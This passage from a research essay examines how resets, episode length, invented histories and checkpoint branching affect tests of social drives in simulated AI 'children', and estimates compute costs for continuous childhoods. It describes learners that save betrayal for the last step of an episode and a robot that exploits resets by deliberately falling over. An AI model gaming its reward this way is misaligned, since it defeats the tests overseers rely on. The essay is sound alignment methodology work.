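A defender of short episodes could reply that the learner doesn't have to live through those 200 hours. The researcher could write a history of the friendship, put it in the learner's memory at the start of an episode, and test what happens next.

Experiments with language models give this reply some support. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two or three copies of a model played together for up to 500 rounds, and each could read a record of up to 80 recent rounds. In one test with a trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the latest two real rounds and replaced the other 78 with invented rounds in which everybody had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but less when they kept more real rounds.

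The invented past worked because these models' weights don't change while they play, so even a real history reaches them only as text. But the invented rounds stayed in view throughout, while a real betrayal disappeared from the record after two more rounds. The test therefore shows that a friendly record makes these models friendlier, but not how long that effect would last if real rounds began to replace the invented ones.

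The same kind of record can also affect different agents in opposite ways. Most of Liu and colleagues' models cooperated very little in the trust game when they had no record. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) reports the reverse for 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Without a record of past encounters, they cooperated about 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 26 per cent with one remembered encounter per neighbour and to 8 per cent with three. These agents could always see whether a neighbour was currently cooperating, which may explain part of the difference. The model's written reasons also became more negative as the record grew longer.

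Long records can also make the outcome depend on early accidents. In Liu and colleagues' public-goods game, one model cooperated 83 per cent of the time with a two-round record, and its three runs hardly differed. With an 80-round record, it averaged 46 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. Three runs are too few to measure this spread well. If a researcher gives every learner the same invented past, this removes any variation that different real pasts would have produced.

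An invented history can exactly replace a real one for the child that chooses between peers A and B in proportion to its past visits, because its choices depend only on its two visit counts. If a researcher sets the counts to 11 and 1, the child will visit A next with probability 11/12, just as it would if it had started with counts of 1 and 1 and made ten visits to A itself. Only one child in eleven would reach those counts by its own choices, so the invented history shows how such a child behaves but not how often the drive produces one.

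A child whose neural network keeps learning is harder to supply with a past, because much of its history is in its weights. If Byrnes is right that a desire forms when a concept is active just before a reward arrives, reading that the younger peer was kind won't make the child fond of that peer. The researcher would have to train the child on the invented events and their rewards, and use only events that the child's own behaviour could have produced. For example, if the researcher gives a record of 40 generous acts to a child that always grabs, the child may exploit a friendship that it could never have formed.

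The companions also need a past that matches the child's. If the child remembers that the older peer forgave it for breaking a cup, but the peer remembers neither the cup nor the child, the peer's first reaction will contradict the child's memory. It is easier to copy a real past than to invent a consistent one, and a checkpoint copies it by saving the child, its companions and their world together.

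Researchers could test whether a supplied past is good enough. They would let one group of children form friendships by their own choices and record everything. They would then give a second group, with the same drive and the same starting weights, those records and companions with matching memories. Both groups would face the same new situation, such as a chance to take a friend's toy unseen. If the second group behaved differently, the first group would have learned something from living through the events that was missing from the records. If the difference remained after the second group was trained on the recorded events and rewards, the most likely explanation would be that the children's own choices mattered.

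## What do resets hide about harm that cannot be undone?

A child that hurts a friend may be able to win the friend back by apologising. If the friend never forgives the child, the harm is permanent, but a reset that wipes the friend's memory removes even that harm. A researcher who uses only short episodes may therefore never see how a learner behaves when it can do lasting damage.

### Reversible and irreversible worlds

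*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a reversible world as one where, from any state, some policy has a chance of reaching any other state. Its example of an irreversible step is a robot arm pushing an object out of its own reach, after which no sequence of actions can retrieve it.

Taken literally, this definition makes every world with memory irreversible. Once the older peer has seen the child break a cup, nothing the child does can erase the peer's memory of it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) offers a looser idea that fits social life better. A state is "escapable" if the agent can get from it to the states where the best policy would keep the agent. A quarrel is escapable if the two children can get back on good terms, even if both remember it.

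Episodic training makes every state escapable because the next reset undoes whatever the child did. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) lists periodic resets among the ways researchers assume that all errors are recoverable.

### The price of a betrayal

Sharma and colleagues describe occasional resets with one formula:

chance of next state = (1 − ε) × (chance under the world's normal rules) + ε × (chance under a fresh start)

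At each step, the world jumps to a fresh start with probability ε and otherwise follows its normal rules. A reset therefore comes after 1/ε steps on average, or never if ε is zero, as in a continuous childhood. Common training setups reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which puts ε between 0.01 and 0.001. For a physical robot, Sharma and colleagues think a person could reasonably intervene every few hours or days, or about every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

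Suppose the simulated child can betray the older peer by trading away its favourite toy. The child gains 50 points at once, but the peer turns hostile, and the child then loses 0.1 points per step until the world resets. Without discounting, the expected loss is 0.1/ε, so betrayal breaks even when resets come after 500 steps on average. The child expects to lose only 10 points if resets come after 100 steps, which makes betrayal worthwhile, but 100 points if they come after 1,000 steps, which doesn't. The reset rate can therefore change whether the same drive looks callous or careful.

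Only resets that wipe the peer's memory matter here. If a researcher mended the cups and returned everyone to their places every 100 steps but wiped the peer's memory only every 1,000, the agent would still lose 100 points for the betrayal.

### A short horizon has the same effect

The learner's discount factor also limits how much of the hostility counts. With a discount factor γ and a reset probability ε, the expected loss is 0.1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). The table gives this loss in points, and betrayal yields a net gain wherever the loss is below 50.

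| Average time between resets | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 steps | 100 | 50.0 | 9.1 |
| No resets | unlimited | 100 | 10 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common choice, the effective horizon is about 100 steps, and betrayal earns the child a higher discounted return even if the world never resets. Removing the resets therefore doesn't change the child's choice, but the child now experiences the lasting harm. It gains 50 points from the betrayal and loses 10,000 to the peer's hostility over the next 100,000 steps. More experience won't correct this, because the child is doing what its training rewards.

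A researcher who counted betrayals with and without resets would find no difference and might conclude that resets don't matter. To test properly whether they do, the researcher has to remove the resets and lengthen the horizon. The children could also differ later on, since only the one without resets grows up beside an enemy.

An approval drive might prevent the betrayal without a long horizon, much as Byrnes thinks immediate approval keeps a student working towards a distant career. If the caregiver sees the betrayal and disapproves at once, that disapproval needs to subtract just over 40 points to make betrayal the worse choice when the hostility subtracts 10. A short episode can test this kind of restraint because it doesn't depend on the child foreseeing the damage.

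### The end of the world or an interruption

Researchers can reduce the problem without making episodes longer. Many algorithms, including Q-learning, base their estimate of future reward in each state partly on the estimate for the next state. When an episode reaches its time limit, the programmer has to choose a value for the next state. If the programmer uses the learner's own estimate instead of zero, the algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption rather than as the end of all future reward.

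*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, calls it termination when the task itself ends and truncation when the researcher cuts it short. If a race terminates after a set number of laps, the learner should drive to do well over exactly that many, but if the researcher truncates the race, the learner should drive as if it will continue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks this distinction as the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

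Whether the program uses zero or the learner's estimate as the value at the end of an episode could decide whether the child betrays its peer. Each step with a hostile peer loses the child 0.1 points and leads to another such step. With γ = 0.999, episodes of exactly 100 steps and a final value of zero, the discounted loss is about 9.5 points for betrayal at the start and only 0.1 for betrayal on the last step. If the program uses the learner's estimate instead, the estimated value v has to satisfy v = −0.1 + 0.999v, which gives −100. The child can then learn the full loss of 100 points, though no episode lasts long enough for it to lose that many.

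Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that short training episodes can teach a physical skill that lasts much longer than an episode. They trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 time steps, using its own estimates of future reward at the time limit, and it learned to hop for at least a million time steps.

They also showed that when the time limit is a real end and the learner knows how much time is left, it can learn to save a harmful action for the last moment. In their "Last Moment" problem, an agent can stay where it is and score nothing, or gain 1 point by jumping into a trap where it loses 1 point per step. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump. In 300-step episodes, their hopping robot threw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained it some distance, but it would have fallen over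 if the simulation had continued. A child trained this way could be loyal for most of an episode and betray its peer at the end, just as it might grab the toys at the last of ten meetings.

One weakness of treating the time limit as an interruption is that the learner can only extrapolate from what it has experienced. The peer's hostility begins at once and stays the same, so 100 steps are enough to learn from. But episodes of that length never include the late scolding for a stolen toy, so the child has no experience of it to inform its estimate at the cut-off. The researcher would have to begin some episodes partway through the aftermath of the theft. Pardo and colleagues also recommend varied starting points, because their method needs reliable estimates.

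### Harm that takes time to repair

Using zero can also make a mistake seem worse than it is, if the learner could have recovered and gone on to do well. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, studied this with a model racing car that can back away from a wall and carry on. Treating each crash as final leaves out all the reward the car could have earned afterwards, and they call this loss a "hidden collision penalty".

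The opposite mistake is to treat recovery as instantaneous. Cars trained on that assumption drove so recklessly that they crashed in every test run on all three simulated tracks. Honda and colleagues instead discounted the rewards that followed recovery according to how long recovery took. Recovery averaged 38 steps on one track, so with γ = 0.99 a crash reduced the value of the car's future rewards by about a third. Cars trained with the researchers' full method crashed in 3 to 33 per cent of test runs, compared with 70 to 87 per cent when training treated a crash as the end.

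Cars whose training counted the recovery time did no better overall than cars that treated a crash as the end, unless the training also subtracted the average reward to stabilise learning. Honda and colleagues also assume that the car can always recover, and leave irrecoverable failures to future work.

A quarrel that takes 40 steps to make up is like one of these crashes. The child may become too timid to disagree with anyone if the program ends the episode at the quarrel, or careless if the program restores the friendship at once. So the program has to let the 40 unfriendly steps happen and count them.

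Robot navigation provides some evidence that learners benefit from continuing after a mistake. Programmers usually reset the world as soon as a robot hits something. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reset it only after the robot's second collision in an episode. After the same amount of training, the robot reached its goal in an unfamiliar environment 80 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent with immediate resets. Similarly, if a designer resets the simulated house whenever something breaks, the learner can't experience what happens when the owner finds the pieces.

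### Continuing learners can take more risks

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) often found that learners were less careful when they took into account what happened after an accident. They trained five kinds of simulated robot to move forward quickly, using four learning algorithms. When a robot fell or flipped over, the program deducted 10 points and reset it to a starting position. The learner counted rewards only up to the reset in the episodic version, but also counted later rewards in the continuing version.

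Wan and colleagues then ran each learned policy for 10,000 steps. In 13 of the 20 comparisons, the policy from continuing training caused more resets than the one from episodic training. The gaps were widest for a humanoid robot, which with an algorithm called SAC averaged 163.5 resets after continuing training and 1.4 after episodic training. One robot, HalfCheetah, needed fewer resets after continuing training with all four algorithms, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In a second set of tests with Atari games, where a reset follows the loss of all lives, continuing training led to more resets in 15 of 18 comparisons.

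The continuing learners took more risks because the penalty for falling was small compared with the reward for moving faster. For the humanoid, penalties averaged about 0.16 points per step, while its faster movement earned about 1.85 points more per step than the cautious policy did. The episodic learner lost more from a fall because it gave up all the rewards that would have followed. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, the number of resets decreased in 15 of 20 comparisons. For the humanoid with SAC, it dropped from 215 to 2, with almost no loss of speed.

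These continuing tasks differ from a continuous childhood because the program still repairs the robot after every fall. They do show that counting later rewards won't make a learner careful if something else repairs the damage. A child that grows up without resets, but with a caregiver who promptly settles every quarrel, could learn to start quarrels freely. An episodic child could look gentle only because its program ends the episode, and all further reward, whenever it hurts someone. Before comparing the two, a researcher should work out how the same harmful act would affect each child's later reward.

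### Fewer resets also make learning harder

A child might behave worse without resets because it has learned less, even if its drive works properly. Sharma and colleagues tested how much standard methods rely on resets by training a simulated cheetah and fish with resets at intervals ranging from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Both did much worse as resets became rarer.

The cheetah's decline is surprising because the cheetah only has to run across an endless plain, so in theory it shouldn't need resets. Sharma and colleagues blamed long chains of estimates, each based on the next, and effectively fixed the problem by using zero in place of the next estimate at every thousandth step. For a child with a long horizon, that fix would hide some of the lasting harm again. It also didn't help the fish, which has to reach a target and then move away before it can practise again.

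Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, EARL, has six robot tasks, such as closing a door, inserting a peg and moving around inside a pen. During training, resets come only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. They score a learner either on how well its final policy does from a fresh start or on how much reward it collects throughout training. A standard algorithm learned to close the door and insert the peg every time when resets were frequent, but its final policy did neither when they were rare.

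Methods designed for rare resets did better on some tasks, and later work narrowed the gap. In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) matched or beat training with frequent resets on both the door and peg tasks. But they note that their environments contain no irreversible states, and that their method may suit such states badly because it explores aggressively. These results measure learning a skill without help, so they are weak evidence of whether a learner avoids permanent harm. Sharma and colleagues also kept the discount factor at 0.99 however rare the resets were, so the effective horizon stayed at about 100 steps.

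Learners can also get stuck in a world where they could undo every change. Wan and colleagues trained a humanoid to stand up in a world where it could, in principle, always get from one position to another. With one algorithm and no resets, it stayed in a poor position for long periods because it explored too little. Rare random resets got it out of that position and improved its final performance. Zhou (2026) also found in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* that random resets speed up learning. A child that could make up with a peer but never tries is stuck in the same way, and a reset would make its social life look easier to repair than it is.

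Lengthening the horizon can also hurt performance. When Wan and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, performance fell in 53 of 60 comparisons, though some of the drops were tiny. A researcher who does this so that the child will care about a lasting betrayal may get a child that is worse at everything. The researcher can check for this by giving the child a task with a similar delay and no other people, such as storing food it will need 500 steps later. If the child can't learn this, its betrayals are poor evidence about its drive.

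### Seeing a rare disaster more than once

Resets also help researchers study permanent harm by letting them watch it happen many times. Suppose that at each step the child has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing something that turns everyone against it for good. A thousand episodes of 100 steps will contain about ten such disasters, each from a known starting point. A single life of 100,000 steps will almost certainly contain one, typically early on, and the child will remain rejected for the rest of the run.

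*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark that varies how reversible its tasks are, builds on the difference between learning with and without resets. Without resets, a learner that faces a constant risk of entering an irreversible state is certain to enter one eventually, whereas ending the episode limits the total risk.

The cap also makes average scores misleading. If the child earns 1 point per step until the disaster and nothing afterwards, it averages about 0.995 points per step in episodes of 100 steps, but about 0.01 over a life of a million steps. The researcher should therefore use the episodes to estimate the risk per step, then calculate the risk over a whole life. This calculation assumes that the risk per step stays constant. If disasters come from grudges that build up over thousands of steps, short episodes will miss most of them. If the child grows more careful with age, short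 episodes will overstate the danger.

Repeated disasters can also teach the child what it couldn't learn in one life. If each reset keeps the learned weights, the child can ruin ten friendships and become more careful, so episodic training may produce a more cautious child than a continuous childhood would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates why learning is hard without such second chances, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One untried action leads to paradise and another to disaster, and the agent can't tell which is which. Trying either one risks disaster, and avoiding both means missing paradise, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

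Human children often avoid doing harm that can't be undone because somebody warns them. In the simulated house, the caregiver could frown when the child reaches for something it can't repair or is about to do something a peer won't forgive. An approval drive would make that frown unpleasant straight away, so the child could learn to stop before it causes such harm even once. A researcher can test this in episodes of a few dozen steps by training the child with warnings about some dangers and then checking whether it heeds a warning about a new one.

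## What would a continuous childhood cost, and which shortcuts keep its history?

A childhood without resets avoids many of these distortions, but it takes much longer to run. Suppose the simulated childhood lasts 18 years, and the child is awake 16 hours a day and makes ten decisions a second. That comes to 18 × 365 × 16 × 3,600 × 10, or about 3.8 billion steps. At 1,000 steps per second, one childhood takes about 44 days to run. If the researcher cuts the same steps into episodes and runs them in 1,000 parallel copies of the house, each at that speed, they take about an hour.

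Extra computers can't shorten a single childhood, because the child has to live through its ninth year before its tenth. They can run many childhoods at once, so the main drawback is the wait to test each design. A researcher who revises the drive specification ten times, checking each version before writing the next, waits about ten hours with episodes and more than 14 months with full childhoods.

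A test of friendship may not need ten decisions a second. At one decision a second, the same 18 years take 380 million steps, or 4.4 days. Slower decisions also make the effective horizon cover more time. With γ = 0.999, that horizon is 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes at ten decisions a second and almost 17 minutes at one.

### How fast simulators run

Recent simulators run far more than 1,000 steps a second in total, but most of the gain comes from running many copies at once. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built nine small worlds in which agents can cooperate or free-ride, and timed them with agents that acted at random. In one, Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, timed a two-player strategy game in the same way.

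The table converts their speeds into waiting times. The fourth column counts the steps from all the copies together, and the last column gives the time until every copy has completed 3.8 billion steps of its own.

| World | Copies | Steps per second in each copy | 3.8 billion steps in total | A full childhood in every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, older version | 1 | 12,000 | 3.7 days | 3.7 days |
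| Clean Up, older version | 1 | 2,700 | 16 days | 16 days |
| Clean Up, SocialJax | 1 | 1,100 | 40 days | 40 days |
| Clean Up, SocialJax | 128 | 780 | 10.5 hours | 56 days |
| Clean Up, SocialJax | 4,096 | 150 | 1.7 hours | 294 days |
| Generals.io | 262,144 | 163 | 1.5 minutes | 268 days |

The older versions are faster than SocialJax when only one copy is running. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) reports the same pattern for some of its own worlds. A researcher who wants one long life may therefore need different software from one who wants many short ones.

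These times leave out most of the work of learning. At SocialJax's top speed, random agents in Coins can finish a billion steps in about five minutes, but training on a billion steps takes up to three hours. If the child's network needs five milliseconds to choose each action and learn from it, a full life takes 219 days no matter how fast the house runs. The researcher could save time by letting the child act at every step but learn only every hundred steps, from a batch of its own recent experience.

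A single life is also harder to learn from, because each moment closely resembles the one before. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, study "streaming" learners, which update once on each step's data and then discard it. They found that the similarity between consecutive steps made training unstable when they added a second learning signal, so they had to change how the updates work. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, limit how far any one update can change the learner's behaviour. Their learners often perform as well as ones that store and reuse experience.

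Researchers have built some worlds that never need to end, such as Jelly Bean World, which generates new terrain as the agent explores. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews several of them. It concludes that experiments in AgarCL, one of the richer worlds, mainly show that the learning problem is still hard, and do not demonstrate stable learning or lasting memory. We would therefore learn little about a child's drive if it forgot its friends in such a world.

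### How many lives a comparison needs

One life per drive specification is not enough, because two children with the same drive can turn out differently. A standard formula gives the number of lives needed in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference the researcher wants to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. When d is 0.5, n is about 63, which a small correction raises to 64. Comparing two specifications therefore takes 128 lives. Running them one after another would take more than 15 years, but running them all at once would take 44 days.

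Detecting a larger difference takes fewer simulated lives. Comparing twenty learners with a drive to twenty without can reliably reveal a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. With ten in each group, the difference must be about 1.3. Groups of ten are common in this field. Wan and colleagues used ten runs per setting, each lasting 3 to 5 million steps, or five to nine days of the simulated child's life.

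The formula assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve, but path dependence could instead split the children into two clusters. If half the children with one drive grow up honest and three quarters of those with another do, the researcher needs just under 60 lives per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. In both cases, the lives must be separate. A thousand episodes from one learner give a more precise measurement of that learner, but they are still evidence from one upbringing.

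### Cannell's simulated societies

Jacob Cannell, who proposed testing altruistic agents in simulated societies, has estimated the cost for a learner as large as a human brain. He assumes 10¹⁶ operations per second for about a billion seconds (30 years), a total of 10²⁵ operations. He estimated that this would take one graphics processor around 300 years, or cost less than $10 million at 2022 prices.

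That estimate covers the computing bill but not the waiting time. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* suggests that a cluster of 1,000 processors could run 100 to 1,000 such agents at about real-time speed or better, provided they share most of what they know. Cannell thinks one agent is less likely to run much faster than real time. A brain-sized agent might then need close to 18 years to grow up, so the 44-day figure applies only to much smaller learners.

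Cannell hopes to get around this by pooling the experience of many copies learning in parallel. He expects human-level AI to need about 20 years of experience, and thinks pooling could shorten that about a hundredfold, to roughly ten weeks. His example is a Minecraft-playing system that learned from the equivalent of ten years of play.

A critic replied that the estimate leaves out most of the cost. Researchers would need many training runs, with different starting conditions and probably whole populations of agents. They also couldn't train the agents on internet data, because it would reveal that the agents live in a simulation. The simulated world would have to produce the internet's knowledge afresh, which the critic compared to simulating a civilisation. Cannell answered that developers will have to do many training runs anyway, so if they do them all inside simulated worlds, the only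 extra cost is one final run outside. He also thinks a world little more complex than Minecraft would be enough for the early tests.

The critic is right about the number of runs for an experiment on a social drive. At up to $10 million a life, 128 lives could cost $1.3 billion. If the caregiver and both peers are also brain-sized learners, the total could be four times that. Cannell's answer helps only if someone would pay for those runs anyway, but a developer trying to build a capable agent has little reason to raise 64 children with the approval drive switched off.

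The number of lives researchers need also depends on how much theory they start with. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, calls simulation testing an excellent idea but would treat it as an extra layer of protection. He wants researchers to have strong reasons to expect a design to work, and to use simulations to check those reasons. If they adjust a design until it passes, it may fail in the real world, which will differ from the simulation in many ways. Cannell replied that researchers may want the theory but mostly have to settle for tinkering, since that is how deep learning progressed. Tinkering suits tests that take an hour, but when each attempt takes 44 days, a theory that predicts where a drive will fail saves years.

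Byrnes also guesses that human social instincts consist of something like 30 separate reactions, and that Cannell expects about five. Removing them one at a time, with 64 lives in each group and one shared comparison group, takes 384 lives for five reactions and 1,984 for 30. Another design needs only 128 lives. It switches each reaction on in a random half of them, so 64 lives have the reaction and 64 don't. This works badly if the reactions depend strongly on each other, as Byrnes's Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward might. With 30 comparisons, the researcher should also expect one or two false alarms.

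### What pooling does to a history

If 100 copies of the child split an 18-year childhood equally, each copy lives for about 66 days. They share one set of weights, so each benefits from what the others learn. But Cannell explains that copies trained this way can share only their long-term memory, because each has its own stream of experience and short-term memory. The resulting network has learned from 100 short histories instead of one continuous childhood, and none of the friendships in them lasted more than about 66 days.

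Pooling also averages out the chance events that make one life differ from another. In the earlier example of a child that visits peers A and B in proportion to its past visits, half of all children eventually give one peer more than three quarters of their visits. Suppose 1,000 copies instead share their counts, with each copy making one visit before the counts are updated. About 500 copies visit each peer in the first round, so the shared counts stay nearly equal. A's share settles at 0.5, give or take 0.02, and the strong attachments disappear even though the drive and the peers are unchanged.

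Pooling experience across copies does no harm when the lesson is the same in every life, such as how to open a door or read an angry face. A researcher could teach those skills in pooled copies with the social drive switched off, then give each child its own copy of the weights and start its separate life. The children would skip the slow early learning. But unlike human infants, they would already be able to read faces when they met their first caregiver, which could hide an effect of early attachment.

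### Surroundings that make resets less necessary

A long childhood teaches an agent little if the agent spends it stuck in one place. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) asked in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* what kind of world would help a learner that never gets a reset. In one task, the agent had to find lettuce and carrots on an eight-by-eight grid and combine them into a salad. In a static world without resets, it often got stuck in corners or in areas with no ingredients, and it solved none of the test tasks. With a reset at least every 200 steps, it solved 12 per cent of them.

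When the training world changed by itself, the success rate rose to 70 per cent without resets and 95 per cent with them. These changes put the agent in new situations much as a reset does, but without returning anything to an earlier state. All the learners took the same tests in the original, static world. Too much change hurt learning, as learners did worse when the chance of a change at each step was 0.5 than when it was 0.1.

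Helpful surroundings also improved learning. In a hunting task, Co-Reyes and colleagues added some tame deer that walked towards the agent. Once the agent had eaten those, only deer that ran away were left, so the task became harder as the agent improved. Learners with such help did better in all five tasks. Each condition had ten runs, and the tasks tested foraging and tool-making rather than relationships.

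In the simulated house, visitors could come, toys could turn up in different rooms, and the caregiver could help a little less each year, all without erasing anyone's memory. These changes are still part of the child's upbringing, so both groups in a comparison need the same surroundings, and the result applies to children raised with that much help.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) studied a narrower reset, which returned a simulated robot arm to its starting position every 50 steps but left its target where it was. Without these resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, because the arm stayed still or jammed against its joint limit.

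Two simple changes recovered the lost performance in simulation. One rescaled the signals inside the network, and the other made the arm's actions more random whenever its average reward stopped rising. On a real robot arm, with one run per method, only the added randomness worked. Farrahi and Mahmood kept the resets that follow a fall, and they consider learning without these resets much harder.

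The program could rescue a stuck child in the same way, by moving its body to the middle of the room without changing anyone's memories. But a child might learn to exploit this, for example by wedging itself behind the sofa to escape a scolding. One of Farrahi and Mahmood's robots could earn the most reward by diving forward, falling over and letting the program stand it up again, until they added a penalty of 500 points for falling. With added randomness, a child whose rewards have dropped because of a quarrel would start acting at random and might reconcile by chance, when its drive would not have led it to.

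### Mending the house and skipping the dull parts

The researcher could reset only the house each night, while the child and its companions keep their weights and memories. Friendships, grudges and reputations would then continue, but material damage would not last, and the companions may remember a broken cup that is now whole on the shelf. The researcher can avoid this contradiction by having the caregiver replace the cup during the day and give something up to do so, in a way that everyone notices.

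Unlike mending the house, skipping time shortens the childhood. If nine tenths of the child's steps pass with nobody else around and nothing at stake, the program can jump from one social event to the next. A life then takes 380 million steps, or 4.4 days at 1,000 steps a second. But the child loses time in which it might have hidden the broken cup, practised being kind or got bored. The researcher also has to decide in advance which moments matter, and could easily leave out misbehaviour that nobody sees.

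### Branching from checkpoints

Suppose a researcher saves a checkpoint of the whole house at six ages and starts 1,000 tests from each. In one test, the child finds a friend's toy unguarded, and in another, a stranger asks for help. After each test has run for 1,000 steps, the researcher discards that copy of the house, and the original child carries on with no memory of the test. The 6,000 tests add 6 million steps, less than 0.2% of the childhood.

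These tests keep the whole history, so the friend in the scene is the child's actual friend, and nothing that happens in a test can harm the child's later life. But each test is short, so it will miss a late scolding or a slow loss of trust unless the researcher lets some branches run longer.

Storage is cheap. Cannell argues that keeping even a human-level agent on disk costs very little compared with running it. Straka and colleagues' network has about 15 million weights, which take up roughly 60 megabytes. Saving four networks of that size every month for 18 years would take about 53 gigabytes. The stored experiences and the learning algorithm's settings would need additional space.

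Branching also allows an experiment that nobody can do with human children. When the child is six, the researcher copies the whole house. The caregiver leaves for a year in one copy and stays in the other. The two children share the same past until the copy is made, and both then grow up to 18, which takes another 29 days per branch. Even two branches treated the same way would diverge by chance, so the researcher needs several of each kind to find out what the departure changed.

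It is tempting to save more by raising one child to six and branching it into 64 lives. That cuts the steps by almost a third, but the 64 children share their early years. If ρ is the share of the variation in final values that comes from before the branching point, m branches are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent lives. With 64 branches and ρ = 0.5, that is about two.

Cannell also suggests pruning worlds that have become uninformative and merging ones that have become similar. Both save computing time but can distort a test of a drive. If the researcher drops childhoods that seem uninformative, the remaining ones no longer show how often the drive leads to each outcome. Merging two worlds leaves a child whose memories match only one of them.

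### Shorter lives

Animal researchers often choose species that mature quickly, and a programmer can design a learner that does the same. If it grows up in 10 million steps, its childhood takes less than three hours at 1,000 steps a second, so a laboratory could run 128 such lives in parallel in an afternoon. Each learner would still have a beginning and a single past, and its mistakes would have lasting effects. Of these shortcuts, this one keeps the most kinds of history for the least waiting.

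A shortened childhood is hard to design because everything in it has to shrink in proportion. If learning to walk in a robot body takes 3 million time steps, a short-lived child spends nearly a third of its life on that. If grudges still last 5 million steps, one quarrel can take up half a childhood, when it would be a brief episode in the full-length version. The designer has to keep ratios roughly constant, such as how many meetings make a friendship and how many friendships fit into a life. Simple bodies help because they leave more of the child's life for interacting with others.

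Some problems may depend on the total amount of learning and appear only in long lives. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) trained cooperating agents on sequences of 100 tasks and found failures that did not appear in shorter sequences. Most earlier studies had used three to ten tasks. Training on 100 took a few hours on one graphics processor. A researcher could therefore raise children with lives of 10 million, 100 million and a billion steps. At 1,000 steps a second, the longest life would take less than 12 days, and any trend across the three lengths would show up well before a full childhood ended.

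### A few full lives

The researcher can also use short runs to choose between designs and reserve full childhoods for the best ones. For example, hundreds of short-lived children could narrow twenty drive specifications to two, and each of those could then be tested in eight full lives. The 16 full lives take 44 days when run in parallel, and the researcher can start them while the shorter tests continue.

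Comparing eight lives under one drive with eight under another can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, so these lives are a poor way to choose between two good drives. They are better for finding common disasters. If a quarter of children with a certain drive turn on their friends late in life, eight full lives have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one who does. If none of the eight does, the true rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 64 lives and no betrayals, that limit falls to just under 5 per cent.

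## Which findings would fail to carry over to a continuous childhood?

Running a full childhood for every question would take too long, so researchers need to know which episodic results to trust. An episodic result carries over when the start of the episode reproduces everything in the learner's past that affects the outcome. To test whether a child will take a friend's unguarded toy, for example, the episode must start with the child's weights and memories, the friend's memories of the child, and anything in the house that affects the choice.

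If all of that matches, the child will behave as it would have at that point in its own life, apart from chance, because the program uses nothing else to choose the next action. A checkpoint meets this criterion automatically. A scene with no history can also meet it, if history makes no difference to the behavior being tested. For example, whether the approval drive ignores a companion who is facing away depends only on who is in the room and where they are looking.

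The criterion covers only what happens before the episode ends. A test at age six can show what the child does at six, but a researcher who wants to know about age 18 needs a reason to think the early result predicts behavior at 18.

### Early measures and late outcomes

Doctors have the same problem when a treatment may take years to affect survival. They often use a surrogate measure, such as the size of a tumour, and hope that it stands in for the outcome they care about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for doing this. Once we know the early measure, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the late outcome:

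P(late outcome | early measure, treatment) = P(late outcome | early measure)

For the simulated child, the treatment is the drive specification. The early measure could be whether the child helps a crying peer at six, and the late outcome whether it is kind at 18. The condition requires that children who helped at six are equally likely to be kind at 18 under every drive specification, and that the same is true of children who didn't help.

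Suppose that 90 per cent of children with an approval drive help at six, but only half of those helpers grow up kind, because many were helping to impress the caregiver. With a sympathy drive, 70 per cent help at six and 80 per cent of those helpers grow up kind. If one in ten non-helpers grows up kind under either drive, 46 per cent of the approval group and 59 per cent of the sympathy group grow up kind. Choosing a drive by how many children help at six would therefore favour approval, which produces fewer kind adults, even though helping at six predicts kindness within both groups.

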